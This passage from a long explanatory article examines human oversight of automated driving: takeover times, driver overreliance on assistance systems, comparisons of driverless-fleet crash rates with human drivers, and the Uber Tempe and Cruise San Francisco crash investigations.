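Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. The machine should shut itself down if doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't achieve that, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. When there is more time, operators can practise on a simulator, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training has to teach general strategies. Operators of the most reliable machines may need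 the most training, because they get the least practice at work.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished three ways in which people go wrong with automation, including misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, such as by failing to watch a machine that needs watching. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help. For example, a Tesla driver interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said the car suddenly braked from 80 to about 40 mph in perfect weather. The driver then avoided the automated feature for about a month, which was disuse if the feature would have made those trips safer.

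The third problem, which Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on human performance. A driver who looks away from the road misuses driver assistance, but the company may already have abused automation by giving the driver nothing to do except watch for a very rare failure.

### Taking over after a warning

A Level 3 car lets its driver stop watching the road and issues a takeover request when it detects that it has reached a limit. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles about this handover. Takeover time is the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one collection of 520 cases, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies and averaged 2.72 seconds.

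The average response time is a poor guide to how much warning to give, because a few drivers take much longer to respond than the rest. If nine drivers take 2 seconds each and a tenth driver takes 9.2 seconds, the average is 2.72 seconds, but one driver in ten would miss a seven-second deadline.

Experiments often give drivers a seven-second warning, but Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that this may be too short for most drivers in real takeovers. Drivers also need time to avoid the hazard after taking control. In one experiment they describe, drivers needed at least four seconds for this to keep collisions within the researchers' chosen limit. A seven-second warning would then leave three seconds for the takeover itself, only slightly more than the average takeover time.

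Warning drivers too early can also cause trouble, because they may treat a request to take over as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The car would also have to predict when it will reach its limit. At 130 km/h, it would have to detect a problem about 250 metres ahead to give seven seconds of warning.

Recent experiments still use very different warning times. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) treats five seconds as sufficient, while drivers in *Highly automated driving* (2025) had eight. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), some participants could sleep in a reclined seat. The simulated car raised the backrest, gave them 30 seconds to take over and then stopped by itself, and a car that can do this safely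 depends much less on how fast its driver wakes up.

Cars on the road may give drivers very little warning before they need to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) describes tests of two real cars in situations that their steering could not handle. On average, one car asked its driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other did so 0.47 seconds before. A driver with an average takeover time would have started to respond about two seconds after the car left the lane.

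### Hazards without a warning

Under Level 2 driver assistance, the human has to notice hazards without being prompted. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 people in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person drove along a 30 mph city street four times, twice by hand and twice with a system that controlled the speed and steering. The researchers told participants that the system could not detect hazards.

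| Hazard | First reaction when driving by hand | First reaction with assistance | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing from the left | 0.58 seconds before the hazard developed | 0.39 seconds after | 0.97 seconds |
| Pedestrian crossing from the right | 0.02 seconds after | 0.66 seconds after | 0.64 seconds |
| Oncoming car turning across the road | 1.64 seconds before | 0.59 seconds before | 1.05 seconds |

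At 30 mph, a car travels 13 metres during a delay of 0.97 seconds. The drivers with assistance were no slower to look at these hazards, so the delay came between seeing and acting. Overreliance is unlikely to explain the whole delay, because the drivers knew the car would not react and met a new event about every minute. When a pedestrian approaches the kerb, a driver using assistance has to decide to interrupt it before slowing down, while someone driving by hand can just ease off the accelerator.

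Staying attentive is also a problem on longer drives. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Their ability to tell hazards from harmless events declined faster with automation than without it.

A fault in the system itself can be even harder to notice. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) describes a simulator experiment with malfunctioning driver assistance and concludes that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to detect the fault by comparing what the car does with what it should do.

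### The garbage bag on the test track

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 106 Volvo employees in a real car on a Swedish test track. The car followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h and drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes. Then the vehicle in front swerved, revealing either a garbage bag or an inflatable model of a car about three seconds ahead.

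| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation and reminders | What happened at the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief instructions, no reminders | The car braked automatically, and 6 drivers also steered |
| 2 | 16 | Written manual, reminders to watch the road | The car did not brake, and 5 drivers crashed |
| 3, hands free | 30 | Classroom training, reminders to watch the road | The car did not brake, and 7 drivers crashed |
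| 3, hands on wheel | 30 | The same, plus reminders to hold the wheel | The car did not brake, and 9 drivers crashed |

In the two experiments where the driver had to act, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 39%.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) report that 95% of drivers who crashed had expected the car to act, despite having learned otherwise. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the object. One driver explained, "At first I thought, no it might handle this".

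Victor and colleagues describe the drivers as crashing with their eyes on the object, and conclude that they did not understand that they needed to act. Attention still made a difference. In Experiment 3, about 38% of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues also report that 70% of all the drivers who crashed had given the road little visual attention during the preceding half hour.

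The drivers rated their trust after the event, so some may have used trust to explain a crash that had another cause. Some also said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous because the test was controlled. Nobody in the experiments drove by hand, so we can't work out from the 28% how many more drivers crashed than would have without automation.

### How success breeds overreliance

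The longer a car drives without failing, the more its driver trusts it and the less the driver watches it. The driver is then unprepared to take over when the car fails. This process can be quick. In Experiment 1, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the car reached the object.

A single failure may not restore a driver's caution. In Experiment 2, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and 6 of the 16 drivers did nothing. The garbage bag appeared 15 minutes later, and 5 of the 16 still hit it.

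This trust has a reasonable basis. If a car has handled 1,000 situations without failing, its chance of failing in the next one is 1 in 1,002 under the rule that BMW's engineers used for their sensors. But the estimate is valid only if the next situation is like the others, so thirty minutes of following a car provide almost no evidence about how the system will handle a garbage bag.

The pattern extends beyond cars. Victor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found that more automation improved routine performance but made it harder for operators to recover when something went wrong.

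### Why failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose a machine fails to handle one hazard in 10,000 and a human driving alone fails to handle one in 1,000. An engineer might multiply these rates and conclude that both will fail only once in 10 million hazards. But the calculation needs the human's failure rate in the cases where the machine has already failed:

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{machine fails}) \times P(\text{human fails, given that the machine has failed})$$

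The 28% from the test track is a rough example of that last term. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Machine fails | Human fails when the machine does | Both fail | Prediction if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 28% | 1 in 714 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28% | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 10 million |

A driver stays alert when the machine fails once in 100 hazards. If the failure rate halves and the driver starts to trust the machine, the two together can do worse than the driver alone. At one failure in 10,000 hazards, the pair is 36 times safer than the unaided driver, but still 280 times more dangerous than we would expect if their failures were independent.

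Even a fully alert driver can also fail at the same time as the machine, because some conditions are hard for both. Thick fog can hide a hazard from both the driver and the car's cameras, much as thick spray could blind two of BMW's sensors.

### What the countermeasures achieved

Driver monitoring, in which the car checks whether the driver is paying attention, changed where people looked. In Experiment 1, glances longer than two seconds made up a median of 11.3% of all glances away from the road. In Experiment 2, with reminders and better instructions, the figure was 7.0%, and nobody looked away for more than eight seconds. But nearly a third of the drivers still hit the bag. The monitoring was unusually good, because a researcher in the back seat watched the driver's face on video and triggered the reminders. Commercial systems make mistakes, and another Tesla driver in the interviews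 reported being warned to hold the wheel while already holding it.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not reduce crashes on the test track. Crashes occurred among 30% of the drivers who had to hold it and 26% of the others. The groups were small, so the data don't rule out a reduction of up to about 17 percentage points. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers reacted faster to unannounced failures when their hands were on the wheel. But a driver who expects the car to steer may hold the wheel and do nothing. Bainbridge described a similar problem in operators who wrote down numbers without noticing them.

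Telling people about the car's limits also did little to prevent crashes. The classroom training in Experiment 3 covered objects on the road and included a video of what to do, yet 27% of the trained drivers crashed, compared with 31% of those who had only read a manual. Training may work better when drivers can see a failure coming. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures, and they took over sooner when a failure was predictable than when it was not. Such training is useful for known limits but does little for conditions that nobody has identified.

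A timely warning had the clearest benefit. In related experiments, a takeover request before the same event reduced the crash rate to zero. A Level 3 car that warns its driver in time may therefore be safer than an excellent Level 2 car that relies on the driver to notice the problem, but only for hazards the Level 3 car can recognise.

Another approach is to reverse the roles, so that the human drives and the computer takes over only if an eye tracker detects distraction. De Winter and other researchers at Delft University of Technology included designs of this kind in a simulator study with 91 people. The system does not announce when the backup is active, so that drivers are less tempted to rely on it. Because the human does most of the driving, this approach also avoids the loss of practice that concerned Bainbridge.

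### Remote operators

The human backup for a fully driverless car sits in an office instead of the driver's seat. If that person drives the car remotely, they see the road after a delay, which *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) identifies as one of the main difficulties. Remote workers who only give advice can also make mistakes, as one did in Austin.

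One operator may have to help several cars. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), participants guided simulated vehicles past road works and could handle several requests at once, within limits. They were more satisfied with two requests than with one, and the vehicles' paths did not become clearly more variable as the number of requests rose. These results are encouraging for a steady flow of requests, but a shared failure could produce hundreds at once. If 20 operators can each help two cars at a time and every request takes three minutes, then after a power cut that stops 400 cars, the last cars will wait 27 minutes for help.

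Experiments on remote supervision also leave out much of the real job. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants supervised a simulated robot exploring a tunnel and could intervene once per mission. The 18 participants in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) watched for hazards and reported them, but did not control a vehicle. Participants who know they will soon have something to do are probably more alert than operators near the end of an uneventful shift.

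### From experiments to ordinary driving

Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. Simulator times could be too long or too short. Participants face no physical danger, which may make them careless, but they also expect the researchers to test them. An owner who has used driver assistance for a year without a failure may be much less watchful than someone who has used it for 30 minutes. Differences between groups in the same experiment are therefore more likely to carry over to real roads than exact reaction times or crash rates. Overreliance also occurs on real roads, as the fatal Uber crash in Tempe and the investigations of Tesla show.

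Driver assistance can still reduce crashes if it prevents enough emergencies. In a paper for the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP, Tough argues that these systems make critical situations less frequent by encouraging safe driving, provided that the driver stays engaged. Suppose a system prevents 60% of emergencies by keeping a safe distance. Crashes fall by 20% if its driver is twice as likely to crash in the remaining 40%, but rise by 20% if the driver is three times as likely.

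Experiments on emergencies measure only how well the driver responds, so they cannot show which of these outcomes is closer to what actually happens. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of early adopters in which crashes were more frequent with the assistance feature on, which suggests that such a feature can make driving more dangerous overall. A system that prevents more emergencies or keeps its driver more alert could have the opposite effect.

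## Crash records of driverless fleets

Crash records show how often driverless cars crash in ordinary use only if their mileage is also known. Almost all the evidence on their crash rates in the United States comes from Waymo's cars, because its competitors publish little or no mileage.

### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing driverless fleets with human drivers first requires counting the same kinds of crash. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, which until June 2025 included almost any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or at least roughly $1,000 of damage, and they fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes.

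For *Rise of the machines*, the full paper behind the IIHS comparison, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or famous name. Their judgments greatly change Waymo's crash record over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

| Waymo crashes included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
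|---|---|---|---|
| Every contact on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Those a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a reasonable person would clearly report | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The researchers used the middle row, which counts the doubtful cases against Waymo. For Waymo's rate to equal the human one, they would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 reportable crashes as too minor, nearly half of the 308 they set aside. A smaller error is plausible. Across all companies, 16% of the reports they judged too minor mentioned police involvement, and counting that share of Waymo's 308 as reportable would shrink the difference from 68% to about 44%. But about a third of the reports on crashes they judged clearly reportable did not mention the police, so they also counted some crashes they should have left out.

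A fair comparison also requires the cars and the humans to drive in similar places. Teoh and colleagues used human crashes from the same urban areas and left out freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not then operate. They could not match the time of day or the speed limit, because they had no human mileage broken down that way. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Slow streets make severe crashes less likely, but crowded streets make minor crashes more likely, so the net effect on the comparison is unclear.

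Crash rates are easy to compare incorrectly even when everyone's mileage is known. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the rate is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A company counts the crashes of its own cars, so its rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. Waymo gives the national rates for 2022 as 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the first figure would make it look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

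Most of these comparisons count every crash a car is in, regardless of blame, which is one of the two tests that Koopman and Widen want a machine to pass. The human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. It is the right benchmark for the effect of replacing current driving, but a car can beat it without driving as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

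### The insurance institute's results

Teoh and colleagues work for IIHS, which car insurers fund, and their comparison is the most independent of those that use mileage. They took their crash data from federal reports and state police records, but had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles its cars drove.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
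| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

In Austin, Waymo had two crashes where human drivers would have had 1.9, a difference the IIHS press release rounds to 4%. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. The San Francisco data are more informative, with 25 crashes where human drivers would have had about 38, but the 95% confidence interval still ranges from about 4% to 58% below the human rate. For all four areas together, the interval is 60% to 75% below the human rate.

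Waymo's miles and the human miles are spread differently across the four areas, but this has a negligible effect on the overall figure. Weighting each area's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a reduction of 67%.

The researchers also found 81% fewer injury crashes, based on 14 such crashes. Seven more crashes were reported with unknown severity. If all seven involved an injury, the reduction would be about 72%.

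The reductions varied by type of crash. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice, while human drivers would have done so about 22 times. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 13 times, while human drivers would have been hit about 22 times, and this smaller reduction could be due to chance. Three crashes involved cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, and one involved a pedestrian. These numbers are far too small to show whether the cars shift risk onto cyclists or pedestrians.

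### Comparing the mix of crashes

Researchers can study what kinds of crashes a fleet has even if they don't know how far it has driven. Jang's preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses this approach to include every company that files federal reports. It compares driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

Two types of crash made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human-driven ones. For collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the driverless share was 23% to 46% of the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 19% to 56%. Halving every type of crash would leave these shares unchanged, so the result suggests that automated cars are especially good at avoiding these two types, but it does not show whether they crash less often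 overall.

Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo, the ratio was similar, at 14 to 100, but there were so few crashes that it could be anything from 0 to 45 per 100.

A language model sorted the crash descriptions by type, and its labels matched the companies' coded answers only 74% of the time. These errors probably understate the finding about single-vehicle crashes, but the finding about turning is less certain. The model's labels also tended to follow the companies' point of view. The recorded damage indicated that the automated car had done the striking in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them, so Jang used the damage records for the rear-end comparison instead.

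An average can also hide conditions in which automated cars do worse. Jang summarises a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles in similar conditions. The automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. Because the study combines driverless cars with driver assistance, its figures are hard to apply to either one. The result on turning also appears to conflict with Jang's own, though Jang counts crossing another vehicle's path separately from other turns and argues that the two studies were designed to answer different questions.

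### The effect of empty cars

Driverless cars often run empty, so fewer people are on board to be injured in a crash. Koopman, interviewed in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), expects robotaxis to cause a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis for this reason alone. He assumes that a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one person the other half, an average of 0.5 people, while a taxi with a driver carries one person half the time and two the other half, an average of 1.5.

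Teoh and colleagues counted 64 crashes, and in 31 of them nobody was in the driverless car. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone aboard. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in crash severity between driverless and human-driven cars.

Waymo's empty cars do not account for the whole reduction in injuries. If they had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, and every crash of unknown severity were counted as an injury crash for both Waymo and the human drivers, Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds lower than the human rate. Airbags provide another check, because Waymo says its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, the same reduction as for injuries.

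### Studies with Waymo's participation

In two studies with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims for Waymo's cars with those for human drivers. Unlike the crash counts, these claims depend partly on who was at fault. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and the second about 25 million. According to Waymo, the second found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This largely addresses the concern that Waymo's results are better merely because its cars are new and have modern safety equipment.

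In 2025, Kusano and colleagues, who research safety for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed comparison of the company's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles. They divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. An earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles had found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones.

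Waymo uses the same methods for the figures on its website, which cover 271.3 million miles through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The second figure compares about three crashes with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Allowing for chance, the reduction in these more serious crashes could be from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it has not obtained the police report by publication, and even one or two missing cases would matter with a count of three.

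| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

These figures show no sign that risk has shifted to pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Waymo does not count road workers or children getting off a school bus separately, so the figures cannot rule out a shift to those groups.

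Waymo also raises the human injury rate in its benchmark because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous.

The benchmarks differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS benchmark used by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Unreported crashes explain only part of the gap. Most of the rest probably arises because the IIHS researchers averaged over the whole urban area. If the IIHS benchmark, corrected for unreported crashes, replaced Waymo's, the reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's benchmark better reflects the streets its cars use, and the company publishes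 the files needed to check it, but the size of the benefit depends on the company's choice of benchmark.

Cumulative totals are also slow to show a recent decline in safety. In its previous release, Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes over more than 220 million miles through March 2026. If the injury rate had then doubled in the three months to June, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only to about 79%.

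An outside review of individual crash reports, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The reviewers conclude that Waymo could not have prevented most of the 78, but they relied on Waymo's own descriptions. Jang's language model made errors about who struck whom when it processed this kind of text.

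### Zipper and Piper on what we know

In January 2026, before the IIHS study, Zipper argued in Bloomberg that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver. Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument with *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. She disclosed that her wife works for Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo.

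Zipper and Piper partly disagreed about who had done the analysis. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent study and that researchers lacked the raw data. Piper answered that anyone could download the crash data. She asked Timothy Lee of Understanding AI whether Waymo was withholding anything important from its crash statistics, and he couldn't think of anything obvious. Lee agreed that outside analysis would be more credible, but said that nobody else had done it.

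Teoh and colleagues published theirs six months later, which greatly weakens Liu's objection. They still had to take the mileage from Waymo, but Waymo would have to be overstating its miles about threefold to make an ordinary human crash rate look 68% lower.

Liu also objected that Waymo drives mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on faster roads. Piper replied that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the national average, so a comparison with local streets makes Waymo look better. The IIHS results support Piper on crash frequency, since they exclude human driving on freeways and still show a large reduction.

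Zipper and Piper were also writing about different companies. Zipper's claim covers all robotaxis, including those of Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. Piper compared grouping them together to judging airliners by the crashes of small private planes, and said that cities have to decide whether to allow Waymo in particular. That is a good answer for a regulator who issues permits company by company, as California does, but a legislature writing one law for every operator also needs evidence about the others.

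Zipper raised the issue of remote workers, which the crash rates do not resolve. Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim should include how much human help the cars receive. Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. Its crash record comes from cars that had this help available, so it provides little evidence of how they would perform if many needed help at once.

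### Deaths per mile

Zipper's strongest-sounding figure was the rate of fatal crashes. By then, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, without being directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, whereas Americans drive about 80 million miles per traffic death. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that miles per death was the most accurate measure of safety available.

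Piper pointed out that the human figure divides all miles driven by all deaths, while the Waymo figure assigns the whole death to one of the vehicles involved. Many fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so a fleet will generally look worse by the second method. A consistent comparison could either count involvements in fatal crashes for humans too, which Piper estimates at one per 56 million miles, or divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, as Koopman favours. One of the crashes involved three vehicles and the other seven, so by his method Waymo's share was a third of one death plus a seventh of the other, or about 0.47 deaths.

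| Method | Waymo, miles per event | Human drivers, miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Zipper's comparison, with mismatched counts | 64 million | 80 million |
| Involvements in fatal crashes | 64 million | 56 million |
| Deaths shared among the vehicles | 270 million | 80 million |

The same two crashes can therefore make Waymo look somewhat more dangerous than human drivers, slightly safer, or more than three times as safe. Zipper's comparison is wrong, and the other two are nearly worthless as evidence because one more crash would change them so much. Piper acknowledges this and bases her case on injuries and airbag deployments. Koopman thinks a clear comparison of deaths will take about 2 billion miles of driving. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about fatal crashes alone.

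The count has since risen. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of an empty Waymo. Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August 2026 and notes that nobody has proved what caused them. At Piper's rate of one involvement per 56 million miles, human drivers would be expected to be involved in about five fatal crashes over 271 million miles, with about a 29% chance of three or fewer. The count may now be higher than three, because Wong (2026), in *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*, reports that a crash on 16 November involving two Waymos left one person with life-threatening injuries.

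How well injury rates predict death rates is a matter of judgement. Piper thinks that a car with far fewer serious crashes will very probably have fewer fatal ones. That is reasonable for familiar causes of death, such as speeding and drunk driving, which the cars largely avoid, but weaker for failures that human drivers don't have. A car that almost never has minor crashes could still cause a fatal one by misreading a scene at high speed, and the injury record would give little warning.

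Zipper shares Koopman's concern that cheap robotaxis will lead to more driving, but the increase would have to be very large to cancel Waymo's reported benefit. Waymo's reported injury crash rate is 82% below that of human drivers, so injury crashes would increase only if each human-driven mile replaced led to more than 4.5 extra robotaxi miles. The benefit would be smaller if some passengers switched from buses or trains.

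### Conditions missing from the record

Waymo's benchmark covers only surface streets. The company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, so we can learn almost nothing from the 82% reduction about how safe its cars are at 65 mph. Liu also suggests that robotaxi passengers may neglect their seat belts, which would matter most in fast crashes.

The record also provides little evidence about bad weather. Waymo says that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow. Only two of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted happened on wet roads, but they had no figures for miles driven on wet roads, so the low count could mean that the cars handle rain very well or that they rarely encountered it. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to the places where Waymo expands next.

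The comparison leaves out some harm involving driverless cars. To match police data, Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car. In October 2025, according to Understanding AI, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane, and an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. As described, neither vehicle touched the Waymo, so the comparison would omit this crash even if it included freeways. The human benchmark omits similar crashes, but stopping in a dangerous place is a typical fallback for a driverless system that cannot handle a situation, and human drivers do it less often. Blocking an ambulance also does not count toward a car's crash rate.

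### Companies that publish no mileage

Teoh and colleagues found 89 police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving Waymo, including tests with a driver aboard, 50 involving Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, and 10 involving Zoox. They could not calculate crash rates for Cruise or Zoox because neither company published the necessary mileage. Depending on how many miles it drove, Cruise could have been safer than Waymo or several times more dangerous.

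Tesla's record is even harder to interpret. Audacy reported 15 incidents involving Tesla's robotaxis since their launch in Austin in June 2025, compared with 60 for Waymo in the same city. If Tesla drove less than a quarter as far as Waymo, its incident rate was higher. Tesla also redacts the descriptions in its public filings, so outsiders cannot sort serious crashes from trivial ones as the IIHS researchers did. Joseph Young, a spokesman for the institute, told Zipper there was not enough data to draw any conclusions about Tesla's or Zoox's services.

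The federal order applies only to crashes on US roads, so it gives researchers no record of the fleets that Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide run in Chinese cities. None of the studies above includes those fleets either. Waymo's results can't substitute for data on them, because the Chinese companies use different software on different streets.

Even the US reports need a lot of work before researchers can use them. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 records described only 977 separate incidents, because several companies can report the same crash and each can file updates. The form does not distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only gives advice. Waymo entered "none" as the operator of its driverless cars, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so Jang found that selecting "none" returns almost only Waymo's crashes. Jang also warns against using towing as a sign of severity,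 because companies often tow cars that a human could still drive but that can no longer drive themselves.

NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting crashes in June 2025, which will reduce the number of trivial reports. It still does not require companies to report how far their cars drive. Teoh and colleagues want it to collect mileage every month, broken down by location and by whether anyone was supervising, and to stop companies from redacting entire crash descriptions. They read every report themselves, which they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. Until NHTSA collects mileage, a new company can put driverless cars on American streets without giving outsiders the data needed to calculate its crash rate.

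## Investigations of failures in unforeseen conditions

Investigators can use sensor logs, video and the software itself to explain why a car failed, without knowing how far its fleet has driven. They can find a fault long before it affects a crash rate. Among the best-documented cases are two older ones in which a pedestrian was seriously harmed and the fallback failed or made things worse.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

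On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one employee behind the wheel to supervise. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, published its report in 2019.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, with about 110 metres left to stop, but Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her movement, so it never correctly predicted her path. It detected that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber's engineers had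 programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The employee was supposed to take over if the system failed, but had been looking down towards a phone streaming a television show until about a second before the crash. Uber had earlier reduced the crew from two people to one and disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever the Uber system was driving. The NTSB gave the employee's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor safety procedures and for doing too little about overreliance on the system.

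Uber then removed the delay, kept Volvo's braking switched on and went back to two people per car. In Uber's simulation of the crash with new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber did only limited further testing before selling the division in 2020, so these changes never had a long trial on the road.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too. After stopping, it tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

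Engineers whom Cruise hired to review the crash found that the software had mistaken it for a side impact. The car then pulled over, as it was designed to do after a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but in this crash it added to the injuries of someone the car had already hit.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed how the software responded after a collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles at the time. At those rates, a fleet would have a 5% to 39% chance of having such a crash over that distance, so driving that far without one would have been weak evidence that the software's response to collisions was safe.

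Cruise staff did not point out the dragging in their first meetings with regulators, and California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, so this repair, too, was never tested for long in public use.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

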